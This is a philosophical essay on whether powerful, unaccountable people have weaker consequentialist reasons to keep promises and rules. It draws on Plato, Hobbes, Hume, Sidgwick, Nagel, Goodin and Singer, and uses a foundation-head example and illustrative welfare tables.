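# Whether Powerful and Unaccountable Agents Have Weaker Consequentialist Reasons to Follow Rules

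## What indirect reasons to keep rules are, and what they depend on

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, yet most advise people to keep promises and tell the truth even when breaking the rule looks better. Part of their case depends on how other people treat rule-breakers, and that part seems to weaken for anyone others cannot punish. Suppose the head of a very large charitable foundation has promised a small country that she will pay for its hospitals for ten years. In the fourth year, she becomes convinced that the same money would help millions more people if she spent it on a vaccine programme elsewhere. She signed no contract, she appoints her own trustees, and the country can do nothing to her. Does she have a weaker reason to keep her word than an ordinary person would, or a stronger one?

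### The standard and the method

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good their outcomes are for everyone affected. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, counts only well-being and weighs everyone's equally. On such a view, a promise has no weight of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians hold that breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people, not because the agent once gave her word. So the foundation head has to ask what will happen if she breaks her promise.

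Hardly any consequentialist thinks people should work out, on each occasion, which act would produce the most good and then do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) separates this method of deciding from the standard that makes an act wrong. The standard is that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have produced more good. People can accept the standard and reject the method, because someone who calculates every time may well do less good than someone who follows reliable rules.

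*Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1956) shows the limits of this defence of rules by adapting a comparison from Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Suppose a nautical almanac gives a ship's position correctly 99 times in 100. A navigator does well to trust it if she has no time for the long calculation from raw observations, or if she often makes arithmetic mistakes. But if she has done the calculation and is sure of it, she would be foolish to steer by the almanac when the two disagree. Smart thinks moral rules are like this almanac. We should follow them only as far as we have reasons to rely on them, and it is superstition to keep following them when those reasons no longer hold.

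Rule-consequentialists reject this. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would do the most good, even when the breach would do somewhat better. For them, the foundation head's impunity matters only if the best rules would make some provision for it. Act-consequentialists apply the standard to each act directly, so for them impunity can matter even if the best rules make no provision for it. Their theory calls for whichever method works best for the particular agent, and the Rule Consequentialism entry points out that the best method may therefore differ between Jack and Jill. It adds that in practice act-consequentialists mostly ignore such differences and recommend the same rules to everybody. But great power and impunity may be differences too large to ignore.

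An indirect reason is a consequentialist reason to keep a rule even when breaking it seems to have the better result in the case at hand. Naive consequentialism means ignoring indirect reasons and breaking rules whenever one's own estimate of the immediate results favours it. The EA Forum is a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. Its reference entry *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* describes lost trust, both in society and in the rule-breaker's own group, as the typical harm that a naive consequentialist leaves out.

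### The indirect reasons one by one

The most obvious indirect reason to keep a rule is to avoid punishment. A fraudster who goes to prison loses years of her life, along with whatever good she would have done in them. This reason depends entirely on other people's power to punish the agent.

Detection matters because most other harms of breaking a rule follow from it. Smart tested its importance with a case in which he promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After he is rescued, he gives the money to a hospital instead. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it does not weaken general faith in promises. The remaining harms are small. His habit of keeping his word weakens a little, and he has to lie whenever someone asks what the friend wanted. The reason to protect general faith in promises therefore depends on other people's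 ability to discover a breach, not their ability to punish it. The foundation head can act largely with impunity but not in secret, because a whole country will notice when its hospitals lose their money.

Retaliation comes from the injured party rather than an authority. The victim of a broken treaty may break a treaty in return or look for allies. How strong a reason this is to keep rules depends on how powerful the injured party is relative to the rule-breaker. The small country cannot hurt the foundation, but a large country treated the same way might.

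People who cannot hurt the agent may still refuse to deal with her, even before she has broken any rule. The essay *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) illustrates this with two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for organs because he finds the idea abhorrent. Bob would never do it because the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would rather have Andrew operate on them, since Bob might kill them if he concluded, rightly or wrongly, that nobody would find out. The argument depends on the agent living among peers who can partly read each other's motives, and on her gaining from their trust. Someone who can compel or buy what she needs has less to lose from being distrusted. Philosophers also disagree about how much trust is at stake even among equals. The Rule Consequentialism entry lists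 Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi as arguing that trust would break down in a society of people who calculated the consequences of every decision, and Singer and Lewis as arguing that it would not.

Agents can mispredict the effects of their acts without anyone else's involvement. They often lack information, collecting it can take more effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes with the information they have. The online textbook chapter *Utilitarianism and Practical Ethics* argues that if most people who calculate that a serious wrong would serve the greater good have miscalculated, anyone who reaches the same result should assume that she has too, unless she has special evidence that she is the exception. The powerful might claim to be exceptions here, since a head of government with an intelligence service, or a funder with a hundred analysts, may have evidence that a private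 person lacks. But both also act on whole economies and health systems, whose responses are much harder to predict than a neighbour's.

Self-deception is error in the agent's own favour. Smart gives the example of an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children. Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, observes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country, which he takes as strong evidence that attempts at impartial calculation regularly fail. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that human beings may have evolved to believe sincerely that their own rise to power would serve the group, and then to exploit their position once they had it. If so, the feeling that it would be righteous to take power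 is poor evidence that it would be. He therefore proposes a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

That reason applies even if the agent would never be caught. It depends on the agent's psychology, and Yudkowsky accepts that a mind without the bias would not need the rule. The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and bias can also favour keeping rules, since a person who is proud of her integrity may overrate the case for keeping a promise. But if breaking the promise would also put the foundation head in charge of a famous vaccine programme, she would be unwise to assume that her bias favours keeping it.

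Bentham (1789), the founder of utilitarianism, worked out in detail how bad precedent affects other people. *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act* divides the harm of a robbery into a primary part, which falls on the victim and those connected with him, and a secondary part, which spreads through the community. The secondary part consists of alarm (the fear people feel on hearing the news) and danger (the increase in their chance of being robbed). One robbery makes another more likely by suggesting the idea and by weakening the motives that hold people back. Every known offence that goes unpunished makes punishment look less certain, and people can see that every offender is one person fewer to share in the public's indignation. Bentham wrote that where robbery is frequent and unpunished, "robberies are committed without shame."

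By Bentham's reasoning, impunity can give an agent more reason to keep a rule, because a breach does more damage when everyone sees it and the person responsible goes unpunished. A breach can set a precedent whether or not anyone can punish it, but only if other people see it. Smart's secret breach therefore sets no precedent, while the foundation head's would set a bad one because people would see her get away with it.

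Damage to shared institutions is the most diffuse of the indirect reasons. Mill argued that every lie does something to weaken the trust people can place in one another's word, and that civilisation depends on this trust more than on anything else. He allowed exceptions, such as withholding information from a criminal, but wanted their limits defined. Bentham's example is an unpaid tax, which alarms nobody and has no identifiable victim. One small missing sum may change nothing, but if everyone stopped paying, there would be no courts and no defence. Neither Mill nor Bentham mentions the power to punish in these arguments. The strength of this reason depends on how much the institution relies on the agent. Mill's claim looks exaggerated for a private person's single lie, which general trust will easily survive, but it is much more plausible for a central bank's false statement or a broken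 pledge by the largest donor in a field.

### What a sanction does

A sanction is a penalty that others impose for breaking a rule, such as punishment, retaliation or withdrawn cooperation. Mill called these external sanctions and distinguished them from the internal sanction of conscience, which he described in *Of the Ultimate Sanction of the Principle of Utility* as a pain in our own mind when we violate a duty. Conscience can still restrain an agent whom others can't punish, but it is less likely to stop her from breaking a rule if she has persuaded herself that breaking it is her duty.

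External sanctions have three effects that are easy to confuse. One is to give the agent a selfish motive to keep the rule, because she does not want to go to prison or lose her position.

Penalties also count as harms in the impartial sum. Bentham counted punishment as a harm in itself, though its good effects on others can outweigh it. A consequentialist counts everyone's welfare, including the offender's, so the total must reflect both her suffering and the loss of the good she can no longer do. If the foundation head lost control of her fund in a scandal, and her successor spent the money badly, that loss might be far larger than anything she suffered personally. Even a perfectly selfless agent would have to take it into account.

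The scrutiny behind a sanction also catches mistakes, because people who might punish an act have to look at it first. Auditors ask for the figures, judges hear the other side, and journalists talk to the hospital staff whom the foundation's analysts never met. Sometimes they stop the act or reverse it. Correction, as used here, is the share of the harm from a mistaken act that outsiders prevent or undo.

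An agent who escapes accountability no longer faces sanctions or scrutiny. Without the threat of a sanction, she loses a selfish motive to follow the rule, which makes breaking it more tempting but no more justified. The moral case for breaking it does improve, however, because the sanction itself would have been a real harm. But without scrutiny, nobody will find her error in time if she is wrong, and it will do its full harm. Whether breaking the rule is still worth it then depends on how often she is right in such judgements. Someone who reasons that an objection has disappeared because no one can punish her has overlooked the loss of scrutiny.

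Even when an act is right, others may have good reason to condemn it. Smart thought it would be rational for him to give the money to the hospital, and equally rational for other people to condemn him if a note in a bottle revealed this, because condemnation has effects of its own. A consequentialist can therefore want powerful people to face sanctions even for breaking rules in ways that turn out well.

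### Power and unaccountability

A powerful agent is a person or body whose single decisions affect very many people or very large resources. An unaccountable agent is one whom no one can reliably detect, question, punish or remove. The two often go together, since a powerful agent can buy silence or dismiss an auditor, but each can occur without the other. An elected president under working courts has enormous power and a good deal of accountability, while an anonymous thief and Smart's castaway are unaccountable but not powerful.

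The distinction between power and unaccountability matters because they affect different reasons to keep rules. Unaccountability weakens the reasons that depend on sanctions, and it leaves the agent's mistakes uncorrected. Power makes mistakes larger and gives the agent's example more influence. The thief's mistakes go uncorrected but stay small. The president can make vast mistakes, though a court may stop some of them. The foundation head can make large mistakes that no one will stop. Evidence about one condition therefore may not apply to the other. For example, an experiment that makes people feel powerful while the experimenter watches them may reveal little about what they would do with impunity.

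### Two rival answers

One answer is that powerful and unaccountable agents have more licence to break rules. Much of the ordinary case for honesty concerns what happens to dishonest people, and little of that happens to these agents. They may also know more than the rest of us. Mill's view is a partial precedent. He thought that only people whose actions affect society at large, one in a thousand, need to think habitually about the public good. But this was about doing good on a large scale. In the same passage, he held that people who refrain from an act on moral grounds should recognise that such acts would be harmful if generally practised, and he made no exception for the powerful.

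The opposing answer is that powerful and unaccountable agents have less licence to break rules. On this view, the reasons that no longer apply to them were never the most important ones, and the remaining reasons get stronger with power. Powerful agents' errors are larger, their temptations to self-deception are stronger and their examples are more influential, and no one is in a position to correct them. The dispute is therefore partly about how much each kind of reason matters. The first answer is more plausible if rules are useful mainly because following them saves people from punishment and lost trust, and less plausible if they are useful mainly because they protect everyone from confident mistakes.

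Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, makes the question pressing because almost any broken promise seems minor compared with the interests of all future generations. It appeals to some people who control a lot of money, including the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. No one alive can check whether an attempt to improve the distant future has succeeded, so even an agent who wanted to be corrected would have trouble finding anyone to do it.

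## Philosophers on wrongdoing that no one can punish

### The ring of Gyges

The idea that rules bind only people whom others can punish is much older than consequentialism. In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Glaucon argues for it, although he does not believe it, because he wants to hear Socrates refute it. On this view, the best thing for anyone is to wrong others and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrongs without being able to retaliate. Most people can neither secure the first nor avoid the second, so they compromise by agreeing on laws against wronging one another. Glaucon adds that a man strong enough to resist this compromise would be mad to accept it.

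Glaucon then tells a story about a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, traditionally linked with the name Gyges. After an earthquake, the shepherd climbs into a chasm and takes a gold ring from a corpse. The ring makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He is sure that both men would steal and kill as they pleased.

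Glaucon concludes that people behave justly only because they have to, and that injustice benefits anyone who can get away with it more than justice does. He adds that onlookers would publicly praise a man who owned the ring and never used it, but would privately think him an idiot. Neither conclusion follows from the story alone. The first is a prediction about motives, which Glaucon calls a great proof although he has never observed anyone with a ring. The second is about what is good for the wearer, and it leaves open whether breaking the rules would be right.

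Glaucon also describes a perfectly unjust man, who resembles a modern powerful agent more closely than the shepherd does. This man has no magic, but he has a spotless reputation, money, friends and the strength to use force, and he speaks persuasively if one of his crimes comes to light. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus asks why anyone with superior rank or wealth would honour justice, and suggests that most people who condemn injustice are too weak to practise it. Even the shepherd relies on secrecy only until he becomes king, when he can largely do without it.

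Socrates answers that injustice corrupts the soul and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune anyone can suffer. This answer concerns the wrongdoer's own good. A consequentialist can count the state of the shepherd's soul if it affects his well-being, but he is only one person, and she must also count everyone he robs.

### Hobbes's Foole and his sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), assumed that people are roughly equal in power, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. His chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, or binding agreement. An objector Hobbes calls the Foole asks why anyone should keep a covenant when he would benefit more from breaking it. The Foole is most interested in gains, such as a kingdom, that are large enough to let the winner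 ignore other people's power as well as their disapproval.

Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. If a breach was likely to destroy him, it was unreasonable even if a lucky accident saved him. *Philosophy 433*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Michigan, points out that Hobbes therefore needs to show only that breaking covenants is a bad bet, not that keeping them turns out better every time. He argues that where there is no common government, nobody can defend himself without confederates, allies who protect one another. They would only by mistake accept a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers, and he cannot count on that mistake. Hobbes reasons the same way about seizing a throne. The attempt will probably fail, and if it succeeds, it teaches others to do the same. Bentham later described this harm of bad precedent, but in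 Hobbes's example it falls on the person who set the precedent.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on exposure, since others learn nothing about a man from a breach they never discover. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, gives the Foole the shepherd's ring of invisibility and asks whether he would still have reasons to keep his covenants. One possible reason is that he might lose the ring, and people punish fallen oppressors severely. The Melians warned the Athenians of this when Athens had them at its mercy, and events later proved them right. The other is that victims who cannot tell who cheated them may stop trusting anyone, so that the cheat loses the benefits of cooperation too. Vanderschraaf concludes that neither reason is decisive, because the Foole cannot be certain that people would react so harshly. But a consequentialist does not need to show that cheating harms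 the cheat. If secret cheating destroys trust throughout a community, the whole community's loss counts against it, even if the cheat is rich enough to live comfortably without anyone's trust.

Hobbes accepts that his reply does not work against someone who needs no confederates. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he writes that a man "of power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. He uses this point to explain that God may afflict even an innocent man like Job, because God's right to do so comes from his omnipotence and does not depend on whether Job sinned.

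No human has power like that, since even a dictator needs obedient guards. But the confederates an agent needs may not include her victim. The foundation head, for instance, depends on her staff, her banks and the governments of larger countries. If none of them cares what happens to the small country, Hobbes's reply gives her little reason to keep her word to it.

The nearest human case in Hobbes is the sovereign, the person or assembly that holds supreme power in a state. According to *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, subjects make their covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, so he has no covenant with them to break. He can commit "iniquity, but not injustice", and his subjects can never justly punish him. He still has duties. According to *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, he must procure the people's safety, for which he answers to God alone, and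 he is as bound by equity as the humblest of his people. He also has prudential reasons to rule this way, since his strength depends on his subjects' vigour and negligent rulers provoke rebellion.

Hobbes wrote that when great people injure those below them, their rank makes the offence worse because they have the least need to commit it. He was discussing powerful subjects, whom a sovereign can still punish, but his reason applies equally well to people whom nobody can punish. For Hobbes, then, an agent can be beyond lawful punishment and still have duties. For a reader who does not expect God to enforce those duties, the only remaining deterrent is the danger of revolt.

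### Hume's knave and the creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes a "sensible knave" who needs neither invisibility nor political power to get away with wrongdoing. The knave agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and that no society could last without respect for property. He usually follows the rules, but breaks them when doing so would enrich him without causing considerable damage to society.

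Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. His own answers are mostly about happiness. He says that most people feel too strong an aversion to treachery for any profit to outweigh it, and that even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He adds that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often meet a temptation they cannot resist and lose their reputation for good. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether these answers are fully satisfactory.

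Suppose the knave were benevolent, and broke rules only when she thought strangers would gain more than her victims lost. Hume's appeal to peace of mind would have little force, since she might feel guilty about keeping the rule. His warning about moderation would still apply, because people with good motives can also misjudge which exceptions to allow themselves. Hume gives her another reason to be careful in an appendix to the *Enquiry*, where he says that single acts of justice often do harm in their immediate effects, and that society benefits only because many people follow the general rule. Someone who looks at immediate effects will therefore keep finding exceptions that seem good.

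Hume considers a more radical case earlier in the book, in *Of Justice*. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. Only our compassion would, and the creatures could own nothing because they would have to give up whatever we wanted.

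Hume reaches this case after imagining other changes in human circumstances. If nature supplied unlimited amounts of everything, nobody would need property. If everyone cared for others as much as for themselves, nobody would need promises. After a shipwreck, survivors may take whatever will save them, no matter who owns it. He infers that justice obliges us because it is useful, so it stops obliging us where it is useless. He thinks it would be useless towards the weak creatures, since no inconvenience could come from exercising such secure power over them.

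Hume gives the purest statement of the idea that obligation fades as the gap in power widens. Glaucon and the Foole ask whether a wrongdoer has any motive to hold back, and a critic can always answer that he might be caught. That answer doesn't work against Hume, because his stronger party has nothing to hide. Hume supposes only that the weaker party cannot hurt the stronger, and he concludes that the duty of justice disappears, whatever the stronger party's motives are. He describes only the extreme case, but his explanation allows for degrees. If justice is useful because other people's resentment can hurt us, it becomes less useful as their resentment becomes easier to ignore.

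### How much of this a consequentialist can accept

Hume's argument depends on whose convenience counts. Justice towards the weak creatures may be useless to us, but it would be very useful to them. Later in the same section, he explains that people need secure property to encourage them to work, and that they should keep promises because mutual trust promotes the general interest. A rational creature would also plant more if it knew we would leave its crop alone. Consequentialists count everyone's welfare, and they give a victim's loss the same weight whether or not the victim can retaliate, so they cannot call a rule useless when it protects the weaker party.

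Hume could answer that gentle treatment already takes care of the creatures' welfare. But gentle treatment depends on what the stronger party thinks best on each occasion, so the creatures could not plan around it as they could around a rule.

This reply from impartial concern is limited because a naive consequentialist who also counts the victim's loss may still break the promise. The case against breaking it rests on indirect reasons, and some of these disappear when the victim is powerless.

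Suppose a rich merchant borrows an elderly cleaner's savings and promises to repay her in a year. When the year is up, he would rather give the money to a clinic. He estimates that the clinic's patients would gain 12 units of welfare and the cleaner would lose 10. If she could take him to court and damage his business, the penalties would reduce welfare by another 5 units, including the good he could no longer do. If the neighbours heard that he hadn't repaid her, they would become afraid to lend to one another, a loss of 4 units. With these invented figures, we can remove one reason to repay her at a time.

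| Effect of not repaying | She can punish him and the neighbours know | She cannot punish him but the neighbours know | She cannot punish him and nobody else knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' gain | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Cleaner's loss | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Penalties for the merchant | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost trust among neighbours | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | −7 | −2 | +2 |

The merchant has less reason to repay a creditor who cannot punish him, so Hume's claim is partly true even for a consequentialist. With these figures, though, even without penalties, he is justified in keeping the money only if he can do so secretly. The foundation head's position is like the case in the middle column. If the damage to trust were only 1, the merchant's impunity would make default the better choice even with the neighbours watching.

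All three totals also depend on the merchant's estimates being right. He may not know that the cleaner needs the money for rent, and he may be looking forward to the clinic's gratitude. If the patients would really gain only 9, he should repay her even in complete secrecy. The chance that he is wrong does not depend on her strength, though her weakness makes it less likely that anyone will correct him.

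### Imagined and actual impunity

Philosophers make the ring infallible and the creatures helpless to remove all sanctions and see which reasons are left. The cleaner's loss and the merchant's chance of error both remain, so these reasons do not logically depend on sanctions. Statistics about how often defaulters get caught could not prove or disprove this.

How often anyone is in the shepherd's position is a factual question that a story cannot settle. Socrates accepts that the ring protects its wearer completely, although Vanderschraaf observes that it made the shepherd invisible, not invulnerable. Vanderschraaf treats the ring as a limiting case, with protection that nobody fully has but many people come close to having, such as a masked robber on a dark street or a thief with a stolen credit card number. A head of state or a billionaire may come even closer, but her confidence that nobody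 can punish her is weak evidence that nobody can.

The results in thought experiments are also certain. Glaucon's listeners know that the shepherd will win the kingdom, while a real agent can only forecast what will happen. Hobbes's point that we should judge a breach by what the agent could foresee applies as much to the public good as to personal safety. A ruler who breaks a treaty to prevent a war may turn out to be right by luck, but that would not make the decision a good one.

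Hume's examples suggest that powerful people exaggerate their superiority over others. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were like the helpless creatures, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice and also those of humanity, which were supposed to ensure gentle treatment when justice lapsed. He also observed that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property. He thought men were physically strong enough to keep this up everywhere, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and claim a share of society's rights.

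## Whether holding great power permits more calculation or less

Glaucon, Hobbes and Hume mainly ask what a strong person can get away with. Later writers ask whether someone who governs or spends on behalf of millions should weigh results more freely than a private citizen, even if others could punish her for it. Some think public power calls for more calculation, while others think it gives those who hold it a reason to distrust their own calculations.

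### Nagel on public office

In *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a qualified defence of ruthlessness in office. He observes that men he held responsible for criminal policies in the Vietnam War went on to run the World Bank and the Ford Foundation, and that few former protesters would have felt more than mildly uncomfortable about meeting them. Holding office seemed to reduce their personal responsibility for what they had done, and Nagel asks how much of this reduction is legitimate.

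Nagel thinks ordinary morality is concerned both with what will happen and with what we are doing. The first concern requires us to produce good results. The second forbids certain ways of treating people, while leaving each of us room for a life of our own. The balance is different for institutions because they have no private lives to protect, serve large populations, and divide decisions among many people. Nagel therefore thinks that officials should be more impartial than private people and may, within limits, give more weight to results and use means that would be wrong for anyone else.

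Taxation is Nagel's main example. If a man who earns $2,000 a year points a gun at a man who earns $100,000 and takes his wallet, that is robbery. If the government withholds part of the richer man's salary, under threat of prison, and gives some of it to the poorer man as food stamps, Nagel thinks the coercion is acceptable because an institution designed for the purpose imposes it impersonally. Similarly, a private person may not force a neighbour to help fight off a gang of robbers, but a state may sometimes conscript soldiers.

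This licence has conditions. A legislature can focus on results partly because courts protect people's rights and voters can remove its members. Nagel calls this an ethical division of labour. He warns that officials who look only at their own roles will overlook the limits that other institutions are supposed to enforce, and so think public morality more permissive than it is. He also thinks some acts, such as massacre and torture, remain wrong even when the expected benefits are very large.

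People who do wrong in office sometimes blame the institution they worked for. Nagel accepts that its defects can reduce their responsibility, but holds that this excuse becomes less plausible as the person's power and independence grow. A defence secretary who approved an order, for example, has much less of an excuse than the private soldier who followed it.

Nagel is not a consequentialist. A consequentialist thinks no act is wrong in itself, so she recognizes no absolute prohibitions that holding office could relax. But she can still use his point about the division of labour. If courts, auditors and voters will stop her worst mistakes as an official, she can safely act on her own estimates more often than she could without them.

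### Goodin on public calculation

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin makes the bolder claim that the features that make utilitarianism unattractive as a guide to private life make it a good guide for public officials. Critics call it impersonal because it gives no special place to family or friends, but an official who fed her own children first in a disaster relief programme would be corrupt. Critics also call it coldly calculating. It would hurt to learn that a friend had planned every kindness for its effect, but a minister who does not calculate is reckless. Goodin cites the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that the worst thing one might say about the British and French attack on Suez was that the two governments acted without thinking.

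Goodin also accepts that officials must sometimes do things for the public good that would be wrong for private individuals. But most of the calculation he recommends is about which general rules to adopt, rather than when to break them. One reason is that officials know averages but little about individuals. They can be confident that compulsory seat belts will prevent more deaths than they cause, but they cannot tell in advance which few drivers would survive only if thrown clear. Another reason is that people can plan their lives, and rely on one another's plans, only if they can predict what the law will require.

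His further argument against secret exceptions is that people can infer a policy from past practice. Suppose officials punish an innocent person whenever they think it will prevent a riot. Punishment deters crime only because criminals are more likely than other people to suffer it, so this policy weakens the deterrent.

Suppose a theft is worth 10 units to a thief, the penalty is a loss of 50, and the state punishes 40% of thieves and nobody else. Stealing then carries an expected penalty of 20, so he is better off not stealing. If the state also punished a quarter of innocent people, an honest person would face an expected penalty of 12.5. Stealing would raise that by only 7.5, which is less than the theft is worth.

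The figures also show that the argument is weaker when injustice is rare. If officials punished only one innocent person in 10,000, the expected penalty for honesty would be 0.005 and the deterrent would hardly change. Fear and distrust might still do great harm, but only if people discovered the injustice. Goodin therefore gives officials a strong reason not to adopt a policy of injustice, but a weaker reason not to commit a single injustice they can hide.

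### Founders and funders

These arguments do not automatically extend to a founder or a large funder. Nagel writes that much of what he says about states applies to some degree to charities and revolutionary movements. But he allows officials to concentrate on results because other people have the job of setting limits. The foundation head appoints her own trustees, so she chooses the policy and also, in effect, decides whether it is within the limits. She therefore lacks the division of responsibility that justifies an official's freedom to concentrate on results.

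In a footnote, Nagel imagines a giant with immense power among millions of ordinary people. He doubts that the giant would have to act mainly on impersonal grounds, because the giant would presumably have a personal life with its own claims on him. A billionaire is more like this giant than like a state. She may spend part of her fortune on her family, which a finance minister may not do with taxes. It would be odd if she could keep this private freedom and also have a government's freedom to coerce or manipulate people. A consequentialist would say that the giant must act on impersonal grounds, since he could do so much good with his power, but would still have to ask who could stop him when he was wrong.

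Nagel also says that we expect officials not to enrich themselves, and that those who meet this standard come to feel that it puts everything else they do beyond reproach. A founder who takes a small salary, or has pledged her fortune to charity, could easily feel the same. But Nagel thinks exercising power is itself a rich source of personal pleasure, so forgoing financial gain does not make anyone disinterested.

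Goodin's point about averages applies differently to funders. The foundation head also relies on averages when she compares hospitals with vaccines, but she has few enough partners to study each one, and she can easily make an exception for one country. A legislature can hardly write a separate seat belt law for each driver. In this respect, a private person with great power does have more room than a government to calculate case by case.

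But Goodin's argument about planning applies fully to her. The country may have trained nurses and cut its own health budget because it trusted her promise, and her other partners will infer from how she treats it how far they can rely on her promises to them. Goodin suggests that politicians should honour their campaign promises even, and indeed especially, when they make public policy. By similar reasoning, the foundation head should calculate before she promises ten years of funding, and be very reluctant to recalculate in the fourth year.

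Nearly all founders face some institutional checks, such as courts, tax authorities and sometimes a board that can dismiss them. On Nagel's account, their licence to calculate is a matter of degree and grows as these checks get stronger. A founder who removes her independent directors so that she can act boldly for the common good therefore weakens her claim to act that way.

### Sidgwick's enlightened few

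The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made the classic case for secret exceptions to moral rules in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He pointed out that most exceptions are really more detailed rules. A utilitarian who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot can want everyone to do the same, because such lies protect the ballot's secrecy. The difficult exceptions are those that an agent would not want others to copy. A person may choose celibacy because most people won't, although humanity would die out if everyone did, just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army.

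Sidgwick argued that people would still want to marry if everyone agreed that they may stay single, but that the feeling against lying would fade if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. So a liar who relies on other people's honesty should not let them know he thinks his lie is right. Sidgwick concluded that an act that would be wrong if done openly may be right "if it can be done with comparative secrecy". An act done in perfect secrecy might be right even if recommending it privately to anyone else would be wrong. He added that people who hold this view should keep it fairly secret too, and that some utilitarian conclusions are best confined to an "enlightened few".

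He warned, however, that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a private exception would do no harm. He wanted most people to keep believing that secrecy excuses nothing, because people naturally hide their wrongdoing and concealment damages the habit of telling the truth. When a profession or social group had relaxed a moral rule for its own members, he expected that the change would usually serve their convenience rather than the community.

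Sidgwick identifies people who deserve special treatment by their intellect, temperament or character. He does not mention rank, and a person can hold great power without any of these qualities. Power also makes secrecy easier in some ways and harder in others. A head of government can classify documents and pay for silence, but she acts through hundreds of subordinates, any of whom may talk, and many people are watching her. The foundation head could not use Sidgwick's argument, because she cannot secretly stop paying for a country's hospitals.

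The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked this position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He had in mind administrators who teach the local population simple moral rules but quietly break them, confident that they understand the general good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, both utilitarians, defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They call the position esoteric morality and argue that consequentialists have to accept it. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines an esoteric moral theory as one whose truth would itself give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions.

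One of the cases de Lazari-Radek and Singer use to support Sidgwick concerns a powerful man, a general. In *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), a Polish version of their paper, they describe a soldier who admits to desertion, for which the mandatory penalty is life in prison. He begs the general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two people whom the general trusts know about the offence. The general gives the soldier duties behind the front line, orders everyone to keep quiet and has the records destroyed. Showing mercy openly would be wrong, because the army would fight less well if other fathers learned that they could desert with impunity, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer think it may be right to show it in secret.

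A consequentialist can hardly deny this, given what the example stipulates. But a real general could only guess that nobody would ever talk. By destroying the records to prevent bad effects on other soldiers, he would also prevent his superiors from finding out whether he spares fathers of small children or merely soldiers he likes, and keep others from noticing if he is wrong.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer seem to recognise this danger in their most extreme case. They accept that a surgeon would act rightly if she killed one patient to save four others with his organs, provided she could be certain that nobody would ever know. But they point out that real doctors do not have this certainty. They suggest that even in private it is probably better to say that no doctor should ever consider killing a patient who wants to live, because telling doctors that it could be justified would encourage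 the profession's tendency to arrogance. Generals and heads of state are at least as prone to arrogance as surgeons, so the defence of secrecy gives a powerful agent much less freedom in practice than in theory.

Singer answered Williams in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. He agreed that it is objectionable for one nation to assume that it is wiser than another and entitled to rule it, but said that esoteric morality does not require this assumption. That is logically correct, but the doctrine does hold that some people know better than others what it is right to do. If those people keep their exceptions secret, nobody outside the group can check who belongs to it. Rulers are likely to count themselves among those who know better. Hume noticed how easily Europeans came to think of American Indians as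 creatures to whom they owed no justice.

Walker also asked for a historical example of a successful, well-meant deception by an elite. Singer could not think of one on the spot, though he was sure they existed. He offered the invasion of Iraq as a failure, saying he believed that some people around President George W. Bush knew there were no weapons of mass destruction but hoped to create a democracy. As Walker noted, successful deceptions may stay hidden, so we can infer little from known failures about how often such deceptions fail. For the same reason, a leader considering a noble lie has almost no record of successes to learn from.

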